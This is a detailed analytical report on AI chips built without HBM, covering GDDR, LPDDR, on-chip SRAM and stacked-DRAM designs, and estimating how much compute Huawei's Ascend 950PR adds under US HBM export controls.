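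The bandwidth figures for these cards are unreliable. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports the Intel leaks as 640 data wires and 684 gigabytes a second, but 640 wires at the stated 10.7 gigabits a second would give 856. The lower figure fits a card with 512 wires. Qualcomm lists 0.414 petabytes a second for a rack of 56 cards, which is 7.4 terabytes a second per card, almost the speed of the HBM in a GB200. At 10.7 gigabits a second per wire, each card would need some 5,500 wires, more than ten times as many as the RTX Pro 6000 has. If Qualcomm meant petabits, each card reads about 0.9 terabytes a second, a much more plausible speed for LPDDR.

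It is also unclear how many of the LPDDR cards exist outside laboratories. Qualcomm (2025) announced the AI200 in October and now lists it as "Active", but that does not show that customers have it. Spheron, a GPU cloud company with an interest in the comparison, wrote in an undated post that the chip had not shipped and that Qualcomm had published no arithmetic speed for it. The one large Qualcomm deployment that Tom's Hardware describes, 1,024 chips for the Saudi company Humain, used the AI100, a design from 2019. Intel planned to send Crescent Island samples to customers in the second half of 2026 and to launch it in 2027, according to TweakTown's *Intel 'Crescent Island' GPUs set to have up to 480 GB LPDDR5X* (2026).

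Customers can already buy GDDR cards from Nvidia, as well as the Tenstorrent cards that Wei and colleagues tested. Hadidi's catalogue also lists two generations of Meta's in-house accelerator as current commodity-DRAM chips. The LPDDR designs from Western firms are still mostly promises, so the measured evidence for this route comes almost entirely from GDDR.

Nvidia had planned to go further with GDDR. In September 2025 it announced Rubin CPX, a GPU for prefill with 128 gigabytes of GDDR7 and no HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) reported that the chip was missing from the company's main conference the following March. PC Gamer relays a Korean report that nobody had ordered the circuit boards or memory the chip would need and that the industry regarded it as cancelled. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs*,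 writes that the chip is only delayed, perhaps until 2028. Nvidia chose to work on faster decode instead. That was a commercial choice by a company that can buy HBM, so it is weak evidence about whether GDDR prefill works. Wei and colleagues showed on real cards that it does.

Anyone who can obtain a decent processor can build this kind of chip. It needs no interposer, which Tom's Hardware counts among Crescent Island's advantages because advanced packaging is scarce. The memory can come from CXMT as well as from the three HBM makers. Liu (2026) reports that Powev, a Chinese module maker, was mass-producing 64-gigabyte server modules with domestic DDR5 chips by May 2026. But DDR5 is much slower than GDDR7. A DDR5-5600 module delivers about 45 gigabytes a second, so it would take 36 of them to match the bandwidth of one RTX Pro 6000.

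### SRAM on the processor

An SRAM cell typically uses six transistors to store one bit, while a DRAM cell uses one transistor and a capacitor, so SRAM needs far more silicon per gigabyte. SRAM gets its speed from reading many small blocks at once.

According to Nvidia, its Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit) has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes a second. That is about 45 times the memory bandwidth of an H100 and 1/160 of the capacity. Nvidia sells the chips in racks of 256, which together hold 128 gigabytes.

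Cerebras, an American chip company, takes the idea further. Chipmakers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of processors, but Cerebras keeps the wafer whole and uses it as one chip, the WSE-3. It has 44 gigabytes of SRAM and 21 petabytes a second of bandwidth, according to *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, a SemiAnalysis report (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026). It performs about 15.6 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, or 0.74 for each byte it reads, fewer than even decode needs. Cerebras advertises 125 quadrillion, which assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight operations because they involve zeros. Prefill and other arithmetic-heavy work would leave most of the wafer's bandwidth unused.

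Capacity is the main difficulty. DeepSeek V4, an open Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion weights, according to Xie and colleagues. At one byte each they take 1,600 gigabytes, so an operator needs 3,200 Groq chips, or twelve and a half racks, before storing any conversations. Half-byte weights would halve the number of chips, but ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA* notes that the current chip cannot compute with numbers shorter than eight bits, though a successor due in 2027 will. Hadidi estimates that a tray of eight Groq chips draws 3 kilowatts, so 3,200 of them would draw about 1.2 megawatts. Six of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, with 288 gigabytes of HBM each, could hold the same weights and would draw about 11 kilowatts by Hadidi's figures. The Groq chips would have far more bandwidth, but the operator has to pay for all of it just to fit the model in memory.

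Storing the same weights takes 37 Cerebras wafers at one byte per weight, or 19 at half a byte. Xie and colleagues analyze a DeepSeek V4 deployment on 24 Cerebras systems, which together have just over 1 terabyte of SRAM. They calculate that a customer could get five Nvidia GB300 racks, with about 100 terabytes of HBM in total, for the same money. The spare memory lets the Nvidia racks serve many more users and much longer conversations, though each user gets answers more slowly.

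Spreading a model over many wafers also has drawbacks. Data moves on and off each WSE-3 at only 150 gigabytes a second, a sixth of the speed of one Blackwell GPU's link to neighbouring GPUs. That is too slow to divide each layer between wafers, so Cerebras gives each wafer a run of consecutive layers and passes the intermediate results to the next wafer. Keeping all the wafers busy requires at least as many batches in progress as there are wafers, and each batch has its own KV cache, which must be stored in the same SRAM. Moving caches to cheaper memory off the wafer is slow. In the worked example, the 12.3-gigabyte cache of a 100,000-token conversation would take 82 milliseconds to leave the wafer, although newer models compress their caches heavily.

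Cerebras's offerings are consistent with this analysis. In May 2026, the largest model in full production on its public cloud had 120 billion weights, and the largest preview model had 355 billion. The service accepted at most 128,000 tokens of context, while Xie and colleagues found that almost half of about 432,000 requests from coding agents were longer than that. They also think better cache compression could make trillion-weight models attractive to run on the wafer, so the limit depends partly on how models change.

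Of the three routes, SRAM has the best independent evidence of speed. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis verified on live hardware that Cerebras generated 969 tokens a second with Llama 3.1 405B in November 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). NVIDIA cites an Artificial Analysis benchmark in which the Groq 3 produced 3,400 tokens a second with Gemma 4 31B at a context of 100,000 tokens, four times as fast as the nearest alternative. Gemma 4 31B is a small model, and NVIDIA's announcement does not give the number of chips or simultaneous users. In Usami and colleagues' test, an A100 overtook an older Groq rack in total output when it served more than four users, and nothing yet published on the Groq 3 rules out the same pattern.

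Customers still pay for the speed. OpenAI has agreed to buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras inference capacity for delivery between 2026 and 2028, and Nvidia put its Groq racks into full production in August 2026. Nvidia sells those racks to work alongside its Rubin GPUs, which use HBM. The GPUs read the prompt, store the KV caches in HBM and do the attention part of decode, while the Groq chips handle the blocks of weights between attention steps. ServeTheHome describes another use, in which the Groq rack runs a small model that drafts several tokens at a time and the GPUs, still using HBM, check them with the large model.

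Nvidia projects up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt from this pairing, but Hadidi's simulation gives reason for doubt. It compared systems that split decode in two, as Nvidia's does, with systems that only separate prefill from decode, each tuned to the same power budget. Splitting decode had no robust advantage, and most estimates slightly favored the systems that didn't split it. The simulation has an error margin of about 9%, and it measures how many requests a service can handle within set time limits, which may not be the main concern of an operator who sells the fastest possible answers at a premium.

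SRAM is not getting much denser either. The first Cerebras wafer, on a 16-nanometre process, had 18 gigabytes of it, and the second, on 7 nanometres, had 40. The third, on 5 nanometres, had only 44. Xie and colleagues expect SRAM to shrink no further in the common 3-nanometre process or beyond, so Cerebras's next system will also have 44 gigabytes. Designers can still add SRAM by bonding extra layers on top of a chip, and Nvidia plans to do so with a later Groq chip.

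### DRAM bonded to the processor

d-Matrix, an American start-up, shows how the limits of SRAM push designers towards 3D-stacked DRAM. Its first card, Corsair, held 2 gigabytes of SRAM. In d-Matrix's *Going Vertical*, the company explains the move to stacked DRAM by the need to run larger models. The resulting card, Raptor, holds 32 gigabytes and reads them at 100 terabytes a second, five times the bandwidth of a Rubin GPU from a ninth of the capacity. (Hadidi has worked at d-Matrix but wrote his study independently.)

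Raptor's processor sits face to face on a custom DRAM die, with connections 36 microns apart, or roughly 770 per square millimetre. The short connections also save energy. d-Matrix gives 0.37 picojoules for each bit that crosses between the dies, compared with about 2.4 for moving a bit into the base die of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM. At 100 terabytes a second, that is 296 watts for Raptor, while the same traffic at HBM4's energy per bit would take 1,920 watts, more than Rubin's entire power budget.

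Heat causes the most trouble. A DRAM cell stores its bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the memory has to refresh, or rewrite, every cell at regular intervals. Raptor's designers allow for a DRAM temperature of 105°C, at which the charge lasts 4 milliseconds instead of the usual 32, so the memory has to refresh eight times as often. They divided it into unusually small banks, which they say keeps refreshing to 1.37% of bandwidth. They also put the processor on top, where the cooling plate touches it directly. Even so, Raptor has only one DRAM layer, and d-Matrix's chief technology officer, Sudeep Bhoja, said at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that getting even one layer to work was hard enough.

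Using one layer keeps the card small. d-Matrix calculates that a rack of 72 cards can hold Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights at half a byte each, with room for about 54 users who each have a million tokens of context. It projects 988 tokens a second per user. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody outside the company has measured Raptor. d-Matrix describes only the energy per bit as measured on working silicon, and its other figures are projections. Raptor is due to launch in 2027.

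China's most prominent example is the DF1000 from Dongfang Suanxin, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2024. According to company figures relayed by Mujtaba (2026) in *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech*, the 14-nanometre processor performs 520 trillion 16-bit operations a second and has DRAM attached by hybrid bonding at 6.4 terabytes a second. If these figures are right, it has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100 and nearly twice its memory bandwidth, so it does about 80 operations for each byte it reads, against about 295 for the H100 at the same precision. That balance would make it a good decode chip. The headline figures don't include memory capacity, though, and a single layer of DRAM would probably hold much less than HBM.

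All these figures come from Dongfang Suanxin, and much of the wider case for the approach comes from Wei Shaojun, who is the company's chairman and chief executive, according to City News Service's *New AI chip to boost computing hardware* (2026). As vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, he argued that 14-nanometre logic bonded to 18-nanometre DRAM could match Nvidia's 4-nanometre chips, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon*. The first independent benchmark will be better evidence than any of these claims. The City News Service article is unclear about what the DF1000 is for. It quotes Wei as saying that current chips focus on training, but also says that training chips will come in the next generation, whose design he expected to complete by the end of 2026. Chen's *Nvidia's future challenger?*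 (2026) reports that mass production of the DF1000 should begin in late 2026.

CXMT may become a supplier of such memory. Digital Citizen's *CXMT Explores Custom 3D DRAM as US Restrictions Limit Its Access*, a thin account that names no customers, describes samples and several customer projects. CXMT would make the storage cells and control circuits on separate wafers, using the process that suits each, and then bond the wafers together. The article suggests that CXMT has less to lose from this than Samsung or SK Hynix, whose custom products might take sales from their own HBM. Samsung is interested nonetheless, and at Hot Chips it presented zHBM, a concept that places HBM directly on the processor, with no production date before the HBM5 generation.

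The routes differ in how many units an operator needs just to store a large model. The table assumes 1.6 trillion weights of one byte each and includes no memory for conversations.

| Chip | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Units needed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU in Nvidia's GB200, for comparison | HBM | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 9 | On sale |
| RTX Pro 6000 | GDDR7 | 96 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 17 | On sale |
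| Qualcomm AI200 | LPDDR | 768 GB | Unclear | 3 | Listed as active, deliveries unconfirmed |
| Intel Crescent Island | LPDDR | Up to 480 GB | About 0.7 TB/s (leaked) | 4 | Launch planned for 2027 |
| Groq 3 LPU | SRAM | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 3,200 | In full production |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | SRAM | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 37 | On sale |
| d-Matrix Raptor | 3D-stacked DRAM | 32 GB | 100 TB/s (claimed) | 50 | Launch planned for 2027 |
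| DF1000 | 3D-stacked DRAM | Not given | 6.4 TB/s (claimed) | Unknown | Mass production expected in late 2026 |

### What the substitutes need instead

Commodity DRAM, 3D-stacked DRAM and HBM all start as DRAM wafers, which became very scarce in 2026. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) attribute the shortage to the large amount of memory used by AI models that reason at length and work as agents. Tom's Hardware cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that DRAM prices will have risen by more than 400% between the start of 2024 and the end of 2026. Contract prices rose by 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026. The head of SK Hynix told Reuters in July that demand would exceed the company's capacity even beyond 2030. Nvidia is reportedly testing versions of its next GPU with as little as 192 gigabytes of memory because it may not get enough HBM.

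A company that turns to LPDDR to escape the HBM shortage therefore still competes for the same wafers. Each wafer yields more LPDDR than HBM, but LPDDR cards carry so much memory that they can use more silicon overall. At the densities of SK Hynix's DDR4 and HBM3, the 768 gigabytes on an AI200 take about 21,000 square millimetres of DRAM, while the 192 gigabytes on a GB200's GPU take about 9,600. Newer memory is denser, but a card with four times the capacity will still tend to use more DRAM silicon than the GPU it is meant to undercut.

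3D-stacked DRAM needs far less wafer area than HBM for the same bandwidth. Raptor's memory stores 11.4 megabytes per square millimetre, so its 32 gigabytes take about 2,800 square millimetres. HBM4 stores 21.9 to 26.3 megabytes per square millimetre, so a Rubin GPU's 288 gigabytes take 11,000 to 13,000. Raptor gets five times the bandwidth from about a quarter of the DRAM area. It uses about twice as much area per gigabyte, partly because d-Matrix used what Bhoja called "a not-so-advanced DRAM". The company has not named its supplier. Tom's Hardware doubts that a small start-up has the bargaining power to persuade a memory maker to give up capacity that could make HBM, and a better design will not fix that.

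SRAM machines avoid most, but not all, of the memory shortage. Each Groq rack has 12 terabytes of DDR5. Each Cerebras system has a companion server with 6 terabytes of memory for caches that do not fit on the wafer. Xie and colleagues raised their estimate of the parts cost for the system and server together from $350,000 to $450,000 after memory prices rose.

SRAM machines need advanced logic above all, because every gigabyte takes up space on the most expensive kind of wafer. Cerebras uses TSMC's 5-nanometre process. Samsung makes the Groq chips on a 4-nanometre process, so Nvidia can sell them without using any of its allocation at TSMC, which makes its GPUs. A 3D-stacked chip can use an older process for its logic, as the DF1000 does, but joining the two dies requires precision and an acceptable yield. Raptor's 36-micron spacing is wide enough for ordinary solder bumps, so it may not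 need hybrid bonding. Dongfang Suanxin describes connections less than a micron apart, which require it.

Among AI chips without HBM, China can most easily supply the parts for those that use commodity DRAM. It has its own processors, its own company CXMT mass-produces DRAM, and Huawei's 950PR probably already works this way. Chinese firms can also import ordinary memory, which is too slow for the US controls to cover, but they have to pay the 2026 price.

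The slowdown in SRAM scaling helps China a little. If Cerebras's second and third generations are a guide, a 7-nanometre wafer can hold about nine-tenths as much SRAM as a 5-nanometre one, so a Chinese foundry without the newest equipment would lose little memory per wafer. It would still need 40 7-nanometre wafers to hold one copy of a 1.6-trillion-weight model. Cerebras lays out each wafer as 84 identical blocks of about 550 square millimetres, the size of a large processor, so 40 wafers could instead hold more than 3,000 large processors, before defects. For a country short of advanced wafers, using them for SRAM is a very poor choice unless it needs very fast answers from small models.

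In theory, 3D-stacked DRAM fits China's position best. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, summarises Wei's argument that the country should compensate for lacking processes at 5 nanometres and below by joining domestic logic to domestic DRAM. Mujtaba reports the company's claim that the DF1000 comes entirely from a domestic supply chain. Tom's Hardware notes that China's foundries have good 14-nanometre lines, but bonding logic to memory at scale would be a new capability for them, with heat and yield both unresolved. Yield will become clear only in volume production, because a firm can pick its few good units to show as prototypes. Other governments can also restrict the hybrid-bonding machines.

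Foreign memory makers probably could not fill the gap with custom dies. Raptor's DRAM delivers about 36 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, eighteen times the limit in the US export rule of December 2024. A Chinese designer who wanted a comparable die would have to get it from CXMT, which would have to make it on wafers it could otherwise use for DDR5 or its own HBM.

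## How much compute chips without HBM add: the case of Huawei

Huawei has more reason than any other large chip designer to build AI chips without HBM. It cannot legally buy HBM from the three main makers, and it already sells a chip, the Ascend 950PR, that probably uses another kind of memory. Its 2026 production is therefore the best available measure of how much compute a substitute adds when HBM is scarce.

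### How the supply of HBM caps chip output

If every chip needs HBM, the number of chips a company can finish is

chips = (usable stacks ÷ stacks per chip) × packaging yield

Packaging yield is the share of assembled chips that work. Extra processors do not raise the total once the stacks have run out.

Huawei depended for two years on HBM stacks that Chinese firms bought before the US control took effect. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, count 11.4 million stacks that Samsung supplied directly to China, 7 million of them in the month between the control's announcement and its compliance deadline. Other suppliers bring the total to 13 million. Samsung had stock to sell because it had failed to get its memory into Western AI chips. Chinese buyers also had warning, because US officials had signalled the control for nine months,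 according to AI Frontiers.

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, uses eight of these stacks, so the stockpile of 13 million is enough for about 1.6 million chips if every package works. At the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes, it is enough for 1.3 million.

Epoch AI used the same arithmetic to estimate how many stacks Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumed that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks. By then Huawei had made about 300,000 units of an older chip with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs, which used up 7.6 million stacks at a packaging yield of 80%. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. This remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is sensitive to the assumptions. At a 70% yield, Huawei could make only about 150,000 more.

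### The forecast of 2025 and the estimate of 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stacks to run out by the end of that year. They thought CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. With unlimited HBM, they calculated, China's foundries could have supplied enough processors for more than 5 million 910Cs. They called GDDR and LPDDR unsuitable for large-scale inference and for leading models trained with modern reinforcement learning. They concluded that, without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer AI chips in 2026 than in 2025.

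Ten days later Huawei announced the Ascend 950PR and 950DT. In his keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, promised the 950PR for early 2026 and the 950DT, which has faster memory, for the end of that year. Because the two chips share a processor die, Huawei can finish a processor as a 950PR when it lacks HBM.

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, up from 800,000 in 2025. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Huawei expected to ship the same number. Half of the 1.5 million are 950PRs. The table gives Epoch's unit estimates for each source of memory. One of the other two columns multiplies those units by each chip's arithmetic speed relative to an H100, and the other multiplies them by its memory bandwidth.

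| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents | Total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 | 1.20 million TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | What was left of the stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 348,000 | 1.38 million TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 121,000 | 0.96 million TB/s |
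| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 0.32 million TB/s |
| All | | 1.5 million | about 890,000 | 3.86 million TB/s |

Epoch AI gives the total as 880,000 H100-equivalents. The table's total differs slightly because it uses a rounded speed for the 910C, reported by the market research firm TrendForce. That speed is about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 0.81 of an H100.

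The 2025 forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 chips with Chinese HBM was close to Epoch's estimate of 240,000, although the counts aren't directly comparable because a 950DT does less arithmetic than a 910C and needs half as many stacks. The forecast left out the other 1.26 million chips in Epoch's estimate. About 60% of those are 950PRs, and most of the rest use old HBM stacks that, according to the forecast, Huawei would have used up. Measured in compute, Epoch's estimate is about four times the forecast.

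The judgement that slower memory was unsuitable was only partly right. Nobody has reported training a leading model on 950PRs, and Huawei does not sell them for that. But much of inference is prefill, for which slower memory is adequate. The forecast assumed that a chip could either do all of inference or none of it, but Huawei separated prefill from the rest.

### What the substitute adds

The 950PR accounts for 50% of Huawei's units in 2026, about 43% of its H100-equivalents and about 31% of its memory bandwidth. The share of H100-equivalents is the better guide for prefill, and the share of bandwidth is the better guide for decode. The bandwidth share may be a little high, because Huawei announced 1.6 terabytes a second for the chip, but the Atlas 350, a card it builds around the 950PR, has only 1.4, according to TrendForce. If all 750,000 units ran at the lower speed, their share of bandwidth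 would be 28%.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Huawei's output would be about 3.8% of that, or about 2.2% without the 950PR. Nvidia's shipments would have the bandwidth of roughly 20 million H100s, based on Epoch's figures, and Huawei's would have about 5.6% of that, or 3.9% without the 950PR.

This is a modest loss for a government that aims to keep a lead over China in compute. Nvidia makes 26 times as much compute as Huawei, and would have made 46 times as much without Huawei's 950PR, so its lead is very large either way. Google and AMD add to American production. Huawei also has rivals in China, but Epoch puts its share of domestic AI compute at about 80%, so including them would not change the comparison much.

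The HBM control looks less effective if its aim was to limit Huawei's output in absolute terms. The 950PR adds about 379,000 H100-equivalents in one year, enough for nearly four data centres of 100,000 H100s each, and raises Huawei's output by about three-quarters. If the control was meant to hold Huawei below, say, 600,000 H100-equivalents a year, the 950PR took it past that limit without any smuggled HBM. The chips stay in use for years, so each year's production adds to the last.

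This comparison assumes that the processors in the 950PRs would otherwise have gone unused, which is plausible if Patel and colleagues were right that China had far more processor capacity than HBM. Processors for 5 million 910Cs, a rough upper limit on what Huawei could make, come to about 4 million H100-equivalents, or some 18% of Nvidia's output. This limit does not depend on which of the two chips Huawei makes, because the 950's smaller dies do about the same arithmetic per square millimetre.

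Huawei is nowhere near it, and one reason may be that prefill chips need decode chips to work with. Epoch estimates that Huawei makes one 950PR for every chip with HBM. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a coding service used about 2.6 prefill machines for each decode machine, and a chat service about 0.5. If those ratios held for Huawei's chips, its 750,000 HBM chips could keep about 1.9 million prefill chips busy with coding requests but only about 350,000 with chat. Any additional 950PRs would have to do decode themselves, slowly, or run recommendation systems.

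### How firm the production figures are

Epoch AI based its estimate on how much of each kind of memory Huawei could get and which chip that memory fits. The stockpiled HBM stacks hold 16 gigabytes each, but even the smaller version of the 950DT needs four stacks of 24 gigabytes to reach its 96. Epoch therefore assigned the stockpiled stacks to the 910C, and Chinese HBM and newer smuggled stacks to the 950DT. It calls its figure for smuggled HBM highly speculative.

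Epoch based its estimate of Chinese HBM on SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT, which put the company's HBM production at 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch assumed that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, so wafers started after July 2026 do not count towards that year. In the estimate, Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, which is a tenth as much. Without the adjustments for the ramp and the delay, the 2026 estimate of Chinese HBM would be four times as high, enough for almost a million 950DTs.

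AI Frontiers expected Chinese makers to produce 7 million HBM stacks, far more than the roughly 1.5 million that Epoch's 240,000 chips imply at an 80% packaging yield. Later evidence favours the lower figure, and possibly one lower still. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, published in November, found that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT's listing prospectus mentions no HBM project, and CXMT's HBM3E is reportedly in risk production, an early run before a company has fully qualified the process.

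If Chinese HBM contributed nothing in 2026, Huawei would make about 1.26 million chips, and the 950PR would account for 60% of those units and half of Huawei's H100-equivalents. If Chinese HBM contributed more than estimated, the 950PR's share would shrink. Epoch says that even at the extremes of its confidence intervals, Huawei would reach only 6% of Nvidia's compute.

The number of 950PRs is the most important input and the least independent, because it comes from a press report of Huawei's shipping plans. A lack of memory would not have stopped Huawei from shipping that many. At the density of SK Hynix's DDR4, giving 750,000 chips 128 gigabytes each would take about 37,000 wafers, before allowing for defects. CXMT has three DRAM plants, each able to process around 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware. Memory for the whole year's 950PRs would therefore take less than four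 days of CXMT's capacity, or about a week if half the dies failed.

### Whether the 950PR's memory is HBM

Huawei's Xu called the 950PR's memory, HiBL 1.0, "our proprietary, low-cost HBM", and much of the press has repeated the label. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a Reuters story from September 2026, notes that Huawei has not disclosed where or how the memory is made.

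Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR than to HBM, partly because the chip has the same memory capacity as the 910C but half the bandwidth. In a picture that supposedly shows the 950PR, large modules sit above and below the processor dies, too far away for HBM. The timing also fits, since Huawei began mass production in early 2026, when CXMT made plenty of LPDDR but too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect and the picture is unconfirmed.

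The 950PR's memory may most likely be a custom part somewhere between LPDDR and HBM, which Epoch also considers possible. Huawei's published figures for the chip are 128 gigabytes of memory and 1.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth. Eight leftover foreign HBM stacks would supply that capacity but deliver 3.2 terabytes a second, as they do on the 910C. Ordinary LPDDR is not a perfect match either. CXMT's fastest runs at about 10.7 gigabits a second per wire, so reaching 1.6 terabytes a second would take about 1,200 data wires, more than twice as many as on Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000.

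The Atlas 350 card has exactly seven-eighths of the memory capacity and bandwidth that Huawei announced for the 950PR chip. That would make sense if the chip had eight memory modules, each with 16 gigabytes and 200 gigabytes a second, and the card used seven. Under the American rule, a module of that speed counts as HBM only if it covers less than 100 square millimetres. The modules in the picture look large, which suggests that they would not count as HBM, whatever Huawei calls them.

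Whether HiBL 1.0 is a simple kind of HBM or something closer to LPDDR matters for policy because the two require different manufacturing equipment. If it is HBM, Huawei's supplier needs tools for etching and filling through-silicon vias, and the United States restricts exports of some of them. If it is closer to LPDDR, the supplier can use ordinary DRAM lines that CXMT already runs at full scale, and controls on HBM or its tools would have little effect on it.

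### Deployment and prices since September 2026

There is no public count of the 950PRs in use. Huawei said at its annual conference in September that its Ascend 950 SuperPoDs, which link thousands of chips, were in large-scale commercial use, but it gave no details, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. Huawei designed the largest version, with 8,192 chips, around the 950DT, but the one it showed in July had 1,024. The 950DT was not due until the last quarter of the year, so some of the systems in use may contain 950PRs, which Huawei also planned to sell in SuperPoD servers.

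Huawei has been more specific about its older chip, saying that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C supernodes, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Each supernode has up to 384 chips, so that could be about 400,000 chips, well below Epoch's count of 910Cs. Huawei Cloud would start renting out Ascend 950 clusters on 30 September in China and 30 November in other countries, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

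The largest reported order is for the 950DT, the chip with HBM. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, so other buyers may have to wait. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that Huawei admits it cannot meet domestic demand and so has no plans for large-scale exports. Huawei also claims that Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China, but it has not published figures.

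Buyers pay much more for the Huawei chip with faster memory. Reuters' sources, quoted in The Standard, put the 950DT's price above 250,000 yuan, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. The 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. The two chips have the same processor die, so most of the gap of some 170,000 yuan probably reflects the 950DT's memory and the scarcity of that memory. The 950PR's own price rise does not show that it contains HBM, since ordinary DRAM also became much more expensive in 2026 and buyers who could not get other chips had reason to bid for the 950PR.

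At these prices, three 950PRs cost slightly less than one 950DT. Together they have three times its arithmetic speed and 4.8 terabytes a second of bandwidth, compared with the 950DT's 4. Splitting a model over three chips adds communication time, and three cards draw more power and take up more space. Even so, the shortage has made slow memory competitive in bandwidth per yuan, the one measure on which HBM should win easily. The shortage has also made Epoch AI's price comparison with Nvidia out of date. Epoch assumed a price of $20,000 for a 950DT and found it level with Nvidia's B300 in bandwidth per dollar. At 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, the 950DT offers roughly half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300.

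### The outlook to 2028

Epoch AI's projection for later years counts only Chinese-made HBM and leaves out the stockpile, smuggling and chips like the 950PR. On that basis, Nvidia would make nearly 200 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026. Epoch splits the gap into two factors. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM, after manufacturing losses, and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte.

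Epoch expects the gap in usable HBM to narrow to 11 times by 2028, as CXMT devotes 100,000 wafers a month to HBM and its yields improve. But Nvidia's newer chips will have about 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, so the gap in total computing power will only halve, to about 100 times. The gap in memory bandwidth will fall from 71 times to 32 times. Epoch's figures for Nvidia's 2028 chip are uncertain because Nvidia may reduce the chip's memory to cope with the shortage.

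Chinese HBM again affects the two aims differently. Huawei's compute from it rises eightfold, from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to just under a million in 2028, but its share of Nvidia's output only rises from about 0.5% to 1%. In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, China makes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at least 13 times its total for 2026 but only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia makes in 2028.

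As HBM becomes less scarce, the supply of processors limits Huawei's output more. Huawei could attach less memory to each unit of compute, but it would then need more processor silicon, and the shortage might move to the foundry. A chip without HBM has the same problem, so the 950PR approach helps Huawei most while HBM is scarcer than processors.

Epoch AI found no sign in Huawei's plans through 2029 that it would make another chip without HBM, but Epoch was working from an earlier roadmap, in which the Ascend 960 was a single chip with fast memory. Huawei split the 960 in two in September 2026 (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The 960DT, due in early 2027, has 288 gigabytes of memory at 9.6 terabytes a second. The 960PR, due in the third quarter, has 192 gigabytes at only 2.4 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware, which does not say what kind of memory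 it uses. *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026), from the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, calls the 960PR's memory HBM, but Huawei also uses that word for the 950PR's memory.

The specifications suggest that Huawei is continuing the low-bandwidth line. The 950PR had 40% of the 950DT's bandwidth, and the 960PR has 25% of the 960DT's. The 960PR can also do 8,000 trillion four-bit operations a second, twice as many as the 960DT, which makes it even more specialized for prefill. If its memory is not HBM and Huawei makes 750,000 of them in 2028, the same number as the 950PRs planned for 2026, they would add about 760,000 H100-equivalents at eight-bit precision. That is nearly as much as Epoch expects from all of Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM that year. The 960PRs would add only about a fifth as much bandwidth as those HBM chips, so almost all of the gain would be in prefill.

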